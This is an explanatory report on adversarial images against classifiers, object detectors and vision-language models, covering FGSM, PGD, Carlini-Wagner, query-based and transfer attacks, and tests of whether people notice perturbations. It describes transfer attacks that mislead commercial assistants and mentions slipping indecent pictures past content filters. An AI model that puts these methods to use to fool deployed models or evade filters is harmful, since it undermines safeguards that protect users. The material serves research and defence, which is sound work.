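# Adversarial Images Against Object Detectors, Vision Transformers and Vision-Language Models

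## What an adversarial image is

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered so that a computer vision model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. In the best-known form, the alteration is a faint pattern of pixel changes across the whole picture. For example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to a person, but an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) labels it "gibbon". Researchers also use the wider term "adversarial example", which covers sound recordings, text and computer files altered to fool a model in the same way.

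Accidental damage to a picture rarely has this effect. The pattern works because the attacker calculates it from the model under attack or a similar one.

### A picture as a list of numbers

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Many classifiers work on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. The model receives such a picture only as a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

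A trained neural network is a function that turns such a list into a new set of numbers, the scores. It multiplies the numbers in the list by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple nonlinear steps, and repeats this over many layers. A training algorithm sets the weights beforehand by adjusting them over many labelled pictures until the right answer tends to get the highest score. Ordinary training does not guarantee that two nearly identical lists will get nearly identical scores.

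Models turn their scores into different kinds of output. An image classifier outputs a label, and vision transformers such as ViT are mostly used as classifiers. An object detector such as YOLO outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a confidence. A vision-language model, the kind behind the GPT, Claude and Gemini assistants, takes an image and a question and outputs text. So an error can be a wrong label, a missing or invented box, or a false sentence.

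### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Most people in the field assumed that a classifier which labels a picture correctly will also correctly label any picture almost identical to it. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified picture, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They found such a change for every sample they tried. In one demonstration, they altered unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

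Calculated changes to an image can cause far more errors than random noise, even when the noise is larger. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, calculated changes with an average size of 0.058 caused an error on every picture. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times as large as the calculated changes, caused errors on 5% of the pictures.

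Surprisingly, the altered pictures also often misled networks they had not been designed to fool, a property now called transfer. Among six networks that classify digits, pictures altered to fool one caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another, depending on the pair. Some of that spread comes from the size of the changes, since a few networks needed larger changes than the others.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation based on how small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight has a magnitude of 0.01. Changing one input by 1/255 shifts the score by only 0.00004. Changing every input by 1/255, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly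 cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015. A larger picture has more inputs, so changes chosen to raise the score have a larger combined effect, even though each one stays just as small.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same thing to happen. In their example, GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, changed its label for an image from panda to gibbon after each pixel value shifted by one step.

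These networks are now outdated, and the idea of attacking a learning system through its inputs is even older. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces this research back to 2004 and credits Battista Biggio's group with work on adversarial examples in the same year as Szegedy's. The definition has hardly changed. A recent theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still describes a natural-looking input that is a very small distance from a real one and for which the network gives the wrong output.

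### How large is a small change?

"A very small distance" needs a ruler. The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and the original, value by value. Here are two neighbouring pixels, six values in all, before and after an attack:

| | Red 1 | Green 1 | Blue 1 | Red 2 | Green 2 | Blue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 64 | 200 | 33 | 90 | 255 |
| Altered | 123 | 64 | 196 | 33 | 90 | 255 |
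| Perturbation | +3 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its size is commonly measured in three ways. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, here 4. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. L0 is the number of values that changed, here 2. Some researchers count changed pixels for L0 instead, which would give 1 here because both changes are in the same pixel.

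The measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order. If every one of a picture's 150,528 values changes by 8 steps, L∞ is 8, L0 is 150,528 and L2 is about 3,100. If instead a single pixel changes from black to white, L∞ is 255, L0 is 3 and L2 is about 440. The single-pixel change is therefore about 30 times as large as the first change by L∞, but only about one-seventh as large by L2.

Most work on images uses L∞, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 in either direction on the scale from 0 to 255. An altered image x′ is a valid adversarial example for an original x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model gets x′ wrong, where D is the distance measure the study uses.

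The same budget can appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on the paper. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their change to the panda, one step out of 255, as 0.007 because GoogLeNet converts pixel values to its own scale. What counts as a small budget also depends on the images. For handwritten digits, they used 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 steps out of 255. People could still read the digits easily, but a change that large would be obvious in a photograph.

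A limit on L∞ is a convenience, and Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited and a poor match for real threats. A real attacker doesn't have to obey the limit and can rotate the picture or cover part of it. They defend the practice on the grounds that a precise limit makes claims testable, and that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. However, a model that withstands every change within 8/255 may still fail against a change outside that limit.

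### What the attacker knows

In practice, attacks differ most in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does, and can compute how each pixel value affects each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Some services return a full list of scores, others return only a final answer, and some cut a user off after too many queries.

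An attacker may also send the target model no trial pictures, and instead calculate the perturbation on a public model, the surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who knows nothing of a commercial assistant's weights, architecture or hidden instructions, but has full access to public image encoders, the components that turn pictures into vectors. The researchers caution that such an attacker could test altered pictures on a private account before publishing one, so a success rate from single attempts understates what a patient attacker would achieve.

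Terms for an attacker's level of knowledge and access vary. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists up to four levels, including "gray-box" for partial knowledge and "no-box" for an attacker who has neither knowledge nor direct access. Other authors count no-box attacks as black-box. This report does the same, adding "transfer only" where the difference matters.

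Most research on defences uses white-box tests because they allow the strongest attacks, even though few outsiders have access to the weights of a commercial model. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, whereas resistance to a black-box attack may only mean that the attacker lacked information.

### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong output the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted goal as C(x′) ≠ y and the targeted goal as C(x′) = y*, where C is the classifier, x′ is the adversarial image, y is the true label and y* is the attacker's chosen label. With a thousand possible labels, 999 satisfy the untargeted goal and only one satisfies the targeted goal.

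The gap between causing a wrong answer and causing the attacker's chosen answer is just as visible in current assistants. Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures and made nine altered copies of each, one towards each of the other nine people, which gave 90 pictures. They asked models to name the person. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to name the right person in 84.4% of cases but named the attacker's choice in only 22.2%. For xAI's Grok 4.2, the figures were 95.6% and 54.4%. Each model's two figures come from the same pictures and question, but two reports that each gave only one of them would seem to describe different attacks.

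Whether an attacker needs a specific error or just any error depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to get an indecent picture past a filter needs the filter to classify it as harmless. Someone who wants to hide from a face search can accept any wrong name. Carlini and colleagues include the filter among their examples, along with advertisements that get past an ad blocker. They also list the misread road sign, the field's standard example, but note in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

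### Why a success rate needs its conditions

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It depends on the whole experiment, not just the model. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model (a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants) and cannot be compared directly across threat models or goals.

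The perturbation budget alone can determine whether a model appears fairly robust or highly vulnerable. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a targeted, transfer-only attack on three of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. It succeeded in at most 20% of cases at 4/255, 44 to 51% at 8/255, and 60 to 76% at 16/255.

An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the definition of success as on the perturbation budget. When a model answers in free text, somebody has to decide whether the answer matches the attacker's target. Zhao and colleagues applied several criteria to the same pictures. Human annotators wrote keywords for each target image. Against GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, with a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases if a quarter of the keywords had to match, 50% if half had to match, and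 20% if all had to match. When another language model judged whether the answer carried the target's meaning, the rate was 60%.

Many studies exclude images that the model already got wrong before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that this practice varies. If a model is 80% accurate on clean images and a study counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success, an attack that changes nothing has a 20% success rate.

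There are more ways to define a successful attack on an object detector, because a detector can be wrong in more ways. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that published attacks differ in the detectors, datasets, accuracy measures, object classes attacked and number of queries allowed. They concluded that ranking the attacks fairly from the published figures alone is very hard. One attack in their survey counts as successful only if it suppresses every box in the picture. Others report the drop in mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors. mAP can fall a long way while most objects still have a box.

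An attack's measured success rate varies even when the conditions are the same. Zhao and colleagues use 100 pairs of pictures in their main experiments, and they report success rates of 58%, 72% and 76% for what appear to be identical settings against GPT-6 Luna. Commercial models vary their answers from one query to the next, and a sample of 100 has an uncertainty of roughly ten points either way. In tests of this size, a five-point lead is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

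A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but an attack can fail even when one exists, because no search can check every possible perturbation of 150,528 values. The measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is.

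## How the perturbation is computed

Computing a perturbation is an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for a change that fits the budget and makes the model's answer as wrong as possible. At 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 possible settings, so a picture with 150,528 values has up to 17^150,528 allowed versions. That is too many to try, so the attacker needs a direction to search in.

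A loss function gives one by putting a number on how wrong an answer is. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label. If p is 99%, the loss is 0.01. If p is 1%, the loss is 4.6. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original picture, y is its true label and δ is the perturbation. Attacks on object detectors and vision-language models use other losses, which score boxes or compare embeddings, but the search works the same way.

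### The gradient with respect to the image

The gradient, written ∇ₓL, is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. If the slope for one red value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003.

Every deep-learning library can compute these slopes, because training uses nearly the same calculation. During training, the library holds the picture fixed, works backwards from the loss through the layers to find the slope for each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, continues the calculation back to the pixels, and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. One forward pass and one backward pass give all 150,528 slopes.

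### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the gradient into an attack with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker computes the slope for each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by the full budget in that direction. With a budget of 8, slopes of 0.3, −0.02 and 1.5 become changes of +8, −8 and +8. The attacker then clips any result outside the range 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step, which makes that label more likely.

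Under an L∞ limit, each pixel value has its own maximum change, and changing one value less doesn't allow another to change more. The best step therefore ignores the size of the slopes and changes every value by the maximum, as long as the slopes stay constant over the step. Under an L2 limit, the values share one limit on their combined change, so the best step follows the gradient itself, with larger changes where the slopes are steeper.

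### A linear model worked through

Take again a score that is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, this time with weights of +0.001 or −0.001 and a change of 8/255 to each input. If every change matches the sign of its weight, the score moves by:

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

With random signs, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

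The pixel changes are the same size in both cases, but the signed version moves the score 388 times as far. Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model's answer is right, and the model's initial confidence is 99%. The signed version lowers the score by 4.7, which reduces confidence to about 47%, while the other version lowers the score by only 0.012 and leaves confidence at about 99%.

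The example also shows why FGSM uses the sign. In a linear model, no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget moves the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression model, which is linear up to its final step, trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. At the large budget of 0.25 that they used for digits, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

### Where the linear picture fails

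Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so the gradient is constant within a piece but changes at each kink. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every piece that a straight line crosses, and applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version. If the linear explanation held exactly, both ends would lie on the same piece. On their small networks the line crossed many pieces, and for one normally trained network it crossed a median of 36% more per unit of distance than a line in a random direction. Along the line to the FGSM version, the gradient differed from the one at the original image by more than 250% on average.

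In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to an adversarial version and found that the target label's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one above can be true, because a single score can climb fairly steadily along one line while the full list of slopes, which FGSM relies on, keeps changing.

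The linear argument explains well why many tiny changes can add up, but the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to the effect of a large step. In a linear model, a step 16 times as large moves the score 16 times as far. However, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, FGSM causes an error rate of about 63 to 69% for every budget from 2 to 32.

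### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard white-box attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which puts the picture back inside the budget. One run goes as follows:

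1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of its allowed range, and clip to the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 120 has to end between 112 and 128. Seven upward steps of 2 would carry it to 134, so the projection holds it at 128. If the slope changes sign halfway, the value turns round, which FGSM can't do. (The word "descent" is a convention: the method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

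A climb of this kind can get stuck at a local maximum. To see how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture rests on experiments with small images, and restarts helped somewhat in their own tests. One digit classifier trained to resist attack kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start and 90.4% against 40 steps from each of 20 starts.

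The extra steps matter most for measuring how robust a model is. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

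### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner fixed the damage and looked for the smallest change that causes it. For a target label t, their L2 attack solves:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The function f measures how far the target's score is below that of the best competing label, using raw scores rather than probabilities, and it reaches zero once the target has the highest score. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size term. If c is too low, the label never changes, and if it is too high, the search makes a large change early and never reduces it. The attack therefore repeats the search with different values of c, narrowing toward the smallest that works.

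The attack expresses each pixel value through the function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, so the search can't leave the valid range. It also rounds the result to whole pixel values. Rounding can destroy a very small perturbation, so the attack then repairs any damage. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

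Of seven candidates for f, the worst was cross-entropy, then the common choice, which needed perturbations about three times as large as the best candidate did. When a model is very confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image, so the gradients almost vanish.

Carlini and Wagner's attack takes much more computation than FGSM. They used 20 values of c with up to 10,000 gradient steps each, while FGSM uses a single gradient. Their attack's perturbations seem to be close to the smallest possible. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), the perturbations for most images on three ImageNet networks were only slightly larger than an estimate of the smallest that could succeed, though that estimate is not proven.

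### One perturbation for many pictures

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker computes once and can then add to pictures that were not used to compute it. To find it, the attacker maximises the average loss over a large collection of pictures, rather than the loss for one picture, under the same limit on δ.

An early method goes through the collection one picture at a time, skipping any picture on which the current δ already fools the model. For each of the others, it uses an attack called DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would fool the model, adds that change to δ, and projects the sum back into the budget. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. A universal perturbation can't exploit the details of any one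 picture, so it generally needs a larger budget than a tailored one to succeed as often.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker without the weights can't compute ∇ₓL, but can estimate it if the service returns scores. Raise one pixel value by a small amount h, lower it by h, and compare the two losses:

slope for pixel value i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

eᵢ stands for a change to pixel value i alone. Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient for a 224 × 224 RGB image takes 301,056 queries. Practical attacks avoid this by shifting all the values at once in a random direction, measuring the slope along that direction, and averaging over many directions. The estimate is noisy, but PGD only needs a step that roughly follows the direction that raises the loss. Other attacks try random changes without estimating a gradient and keep those that raise the loss.

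If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call attacks that use scores "score-based" and attacks that use only labels "decision-based".

### AutoAttack, the standard test battery

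A researcher who picks PGD's settings badly can make a vulnerable model look robust. The step size may be wrong, or the loss may be so flat that the gradient is useless. Carlini and Wagner found that, for a loss built on cross-entropy, the average slope was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial one.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers wouldn't have to make these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a targeted loss that doesn't flatten when the model is confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, so it can catch models whose gradients mislead the other three. An image counts towards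 robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

Using a fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, and it has become the usual way to report robust accuracy under L∞ and L2 limits. It gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it can't replace an adaptive attack on a defence with unusual parts, such as random steps or a detector that rejects suspicious images.

### Computing on one model, attacking another

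In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate and submits the result to the target. Success depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with perturbations computed on two copies of it. Perturbations from a copy trained the same way lowered the network's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while those from a copy with ordinary training lowered it only to 86.0%.

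The difficulty resembles overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. A long PGD run adapts to quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Most remedies average over something, so that the quirks cancel and the common part remains:

g = average over surrogates k and random transformations T of ∇ₓL(fₖ(T(x)), y)

At each step the attacker makes several versions of the current picture by randomly cropping, resizing or padding it. Each surrogate fₖ processes each version, and the backward pass runs through the transformation to the current picture's pixels. The attacker then averages the gradients, takes the sign and makes an ordinary PGD step. As in the linear model, slopes that agree add up and slopes with unrelated signs mostly cancel. Attackers also commonly add momentum, which averages gradients over time by carrying part of the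 earlier ones into each new step.

### What helps when the conditions are equal

Researchers have published well over a hundred transfer attacks, often claiming to beat earlier ones. Wang and colleagues reran them under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps for untargeted attacks, and usually one surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50. They tested the perturbed images on 13 models: four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defended models.

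Their published averages include the surrogate itself, which nearly every attack fools. The right-hand column below leaves it out.

| Attack | Main idea | Success on the surrogate | Average success on the other 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| DIM | Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 45.6% |
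| VMI-FGSM | Momentum, with gradients from nearby pictures | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| DEM | Momentum, with several resized copies at each step | 99.9% | 65.5% |
| MEF | Searches for flat regions of high loss | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the surrogate first | 94.3% | 85.8% |
| OPS | Combines random transformations with random perturbations | 99.8% | 90.4% |

The top two rows show the overfitting. Taking ten steps instead of one fools the surrogate twice as often, but fools the other models less often. Momentum, varied inputs and gradients from nearby images all help the attack transfer to other models. So does searching for a flat region, where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly. A plausible reason is that another model's loss peaks in slightly different places, and a broad peak is more likely to overlap with those peaks.

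Several attacks published as improvements do worse than older ones in this comparison. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reach 31.0% and 34.9% on the same 12 models, while the older VMI-FGSM reaches 48.8%. AI-FGTM also falls below plain momentum. MaskBlock, which hides parts of the picture in turn, reaches 36.9%, far below the older DEM. Wang and colleagues blame weak comparisons in the original papers. Some papers left out the strongest earlier method of the same kind, and some compared an attack that transforms its inputs with attacks that don't.

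Using more surrogates helps a lot, but most methods of weighting them do little or no better than a plain average. On the nine models that neither experiment used as surrogates, momentum with ResNet-50 alone succeeds in 27.7% of cases, and a plain average over four convolutional networks succeeds in 52.2%. In Wang and colleagues' own results on the same nine models, the four methods they cite for adapting the weights or adjusting the gradients reach 52.6%, 51.7%, 51.4% and 43.2%. These results don't support their conclusion that equal weights are inferior to such methods. MBA, which draws many variants of a surrogate from a single round of fine-tuning, does clearly better than the rest, at 63.0%.

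Targeted transfer is much harder. With the same four surrogates and 300 steps, the plain average produces the chosen label on fewer than 1% of images for each of the four vision transformers. The review's results again conflict with the claim in its text that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally do better than those designed for untargeted ones. The best method in that comparison, L2T, was designed for untargeted attacks and learns which transformations to combine. It averages 53.0% on the 12 models other than the surrogate, while the best method designed for targeted attacks reaches 36.4%.

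The success rate counts every wrong answer, even when the model would have got the unaltered image wrong. Against the model with adversarial training, gradient-based attacks of very different strength all score between 39.7% and 49.7%, which suggests that most of their successes are images of this kind. The attacks also differ in computation, because many of the stronger ones compute several gradients at each step. Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies report how much computation each attack uses. They also recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary files before testing them, since some studies use unrounded pixel values that these files can't store.

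An attacker may not need the latest refinements. Zhang and colleagues misled commercial assistants using plain PGD on an ensemble of public CLIP models, which represent pictures and captions as comparable vectors. Researchers had proposed combining PGD with averaged surrogate models by 2016, a decade earlier.

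## What people notice and what models rely on

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible because it stays within a small L∞ budget, without showing the picture to anyone. Finding out whether people notice the change requires tests with viewers. An adversarial image can look grainy and still meet the definition, as long as a person reads the picture correctly.

### Why a pixel budget is a poor measure of visibility

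An L∞ budget counts a change of 8 steps the same anywhere in an image, but people notice it more in smooth areas than in textured ones. Random changes of ±8 look like grain in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, but disappear into the texture of gravel, where neighbouring pixels already differ by 50 steps.

How easily people notice a pattern also depends on the size at which they view the picture. The eye is most sensitive to patterns with a few light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, and much less sensitive to finer ones. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has 112 cycles across a picture 224 pixels wide. On a phone held at 40 cm, a picture 3 cm wide fills about 4 degrees, so the pattern has 28 cycles per degree and is hard to see if it is faint. If the same picture is enlarged to fill 16 degrees on a monitor, the pattern has 7 cycles per degree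 and is much easier to see.

Colour also affects how noticeable a change is. On a standard screen, green light contributes about 72% of the brightness of white and blue light about 7%, so the same change in light output alters brightness about ten times as much in green as in blue.

Coarse patterns are easier to see than fine ones of the same amplitude. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found that perturbations made of broad, smooth waves are visible at 16/255, so they doubted L∞ as a measure of distortion.

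Other measures follow human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues proposed in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004), compares two pictures one small window at a time. If both windows have the same average brightness, the formula reduces to:

SSIM = (2 · cov + C) / (var₁ + var₂ + C)

Here var₁ and var₂ are the variances of the pixel values in the two windows, cov is their covariance, and C is a constant, 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, that keeps the result stable when the variances are small. Identical windows score 1. Suppose an attack moves every value up or down by 8 at random, which adds a variance of 64 and makes L∞ 8 in any image. SSIM drops to 0.49 in a patch of sky whose values have a standard deviation of 1, but only to 0.97 in gravel with a standard deviation of 30.

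LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues, 2018). It runs two pictures through a trained image network and compares the network's internal activations. The weights on those differences come from people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures is closer to an original. Because LPIPS is a neural network, it is also vulnerable to adversarial images. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen and colleagues (2019) constructed pictures whose LPIPS scores dramatically contradict human judgement.

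The usual measure of colour difference is CIEDE2000, a formula designed so that equal distances between colours look about equally large. Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson used it in an attack in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (2020). Their perturbations were larger in pixel values but harder to see.

### What viewers spotted

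In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested whether people can spot M-Attack-V2, the transfer attack they ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Viewers saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 perturbed and 25 clean, and labelled each one as perturbed or clean. The results are averages over ten groups of viewers.

| Budget | Perturbed pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
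| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the perturbed pictures pass a human check at 16/255. That share depends partly on how cautious the viewers were about flagging pictures. People who flag a picture only when they are sure will miss many perturbed ones and raise few false alarms. The false-alarm rate of 2% suggests that these viewers were very cautious.

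Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, separates viewers' ability from their caution. It converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and takes the difference, d′, which is zero for someone who guesses. Here d′ is about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. Under the theory's usual assumptions, viewers with the same ability but no bias towards either answer would have judged about 82% of pictures correctly at the larger budget and 67% at the smaller, against 50% for guessing. So people could see more at 16/255 than the 42% suggests, and halving the budget made the task much harder.

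These estimates are rough because, with 25 clean pictures, a 2% false-alarm rate is half a picture per viewing. If the true rate were 4%, the 82% would become 78%. The description of the study omits the group sizes, display size and viewing time.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when perturbed pictures are rare. If one picture in a thousand is perturbed, viewers who perform as they did at 16/255 will flag about 20 clean pictures per thousand and have a 42% chance of flagging the perturbed one, so only about 2% of their flags will be right. Most people who look at pictures online also aren't searching for perturbations.

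In a second test, ten participants looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half the pictures were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants chose 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2.

These figures show how visible each attack's changes were relative to the others, not how often people detected them. All 40 pictures were perturbed and everyone had to choose 20, so the four figures average 50% however visible the changes were. M-Attack's 30% means that its pictures looked cleaner than AnyAttack's, and the figure would have been higher without AnyAttack in the set. The set included no clean pictures, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated either.

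The ranking is still informative because it disagrees with the pixel measures. All four attacks had the same L∞ limit. SSA-CWA's perturbations were slightly larger than AnyAttack's in average change per value (0.059 against 0.054) and in L2 (0.060 against 0.057), yet participants chose AnyAttack's pictures far more often. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, describe AnyAttack's output as template-like and of poor visual quality, and a regular template may be easier to notice than irregular noise of the same strength. The same laboratory developed M-Attack and M-Attack-V2, so an independent repeat with more viewers would be useful.

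### Perturbations that sway people

People can also respond to a perturbation without noticing it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They gave an ensemble of ten networks a first layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze, then computed perturbations of up to 32/255 on the ensemble. Viewers saw a picture for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut off further processing, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

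Viewers were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down, which keeps their size but spoils their alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations reduced accuracy less, so noise alone does not explain the loss. When the picture showed neither class, viewers chose the attacker's target class more than half the time.

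The effect was modest and appeared only under unusual conditions. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the common 8/255. At that size, some perturbations visibly altered edges and textures, so part of the effect may come from ordinary changes in what the images show. With more time, people identified the images correctly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023). They showed participants two altered versions of a picture side by side, such as a vase perturbed towards "cat" and the same vase perturbed towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the one perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even at a perturbation budget of 2/255. At the smallest budgets, the preference was only a few percentage points above 50%.

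That is good evidence that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns, but the effect on people is far weaker. The network confidently classifies the vase as a cat, while a person still sees a vase and only slightly favors one answer when forced to choose.

The largest figure comes from an experiment with synthetic patterns. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 patterns that a classifier had confidently labelled as objects, and asked them to guess the classifier's label. People picked that label over a random alternative 74% of the time. Most of the patterns look like abstract designs, so the result has little bearing on photographs with faint noise. In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. They found that the agreement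 varied greatly from picture to picture and weakened when the alternative labels were more plausible.
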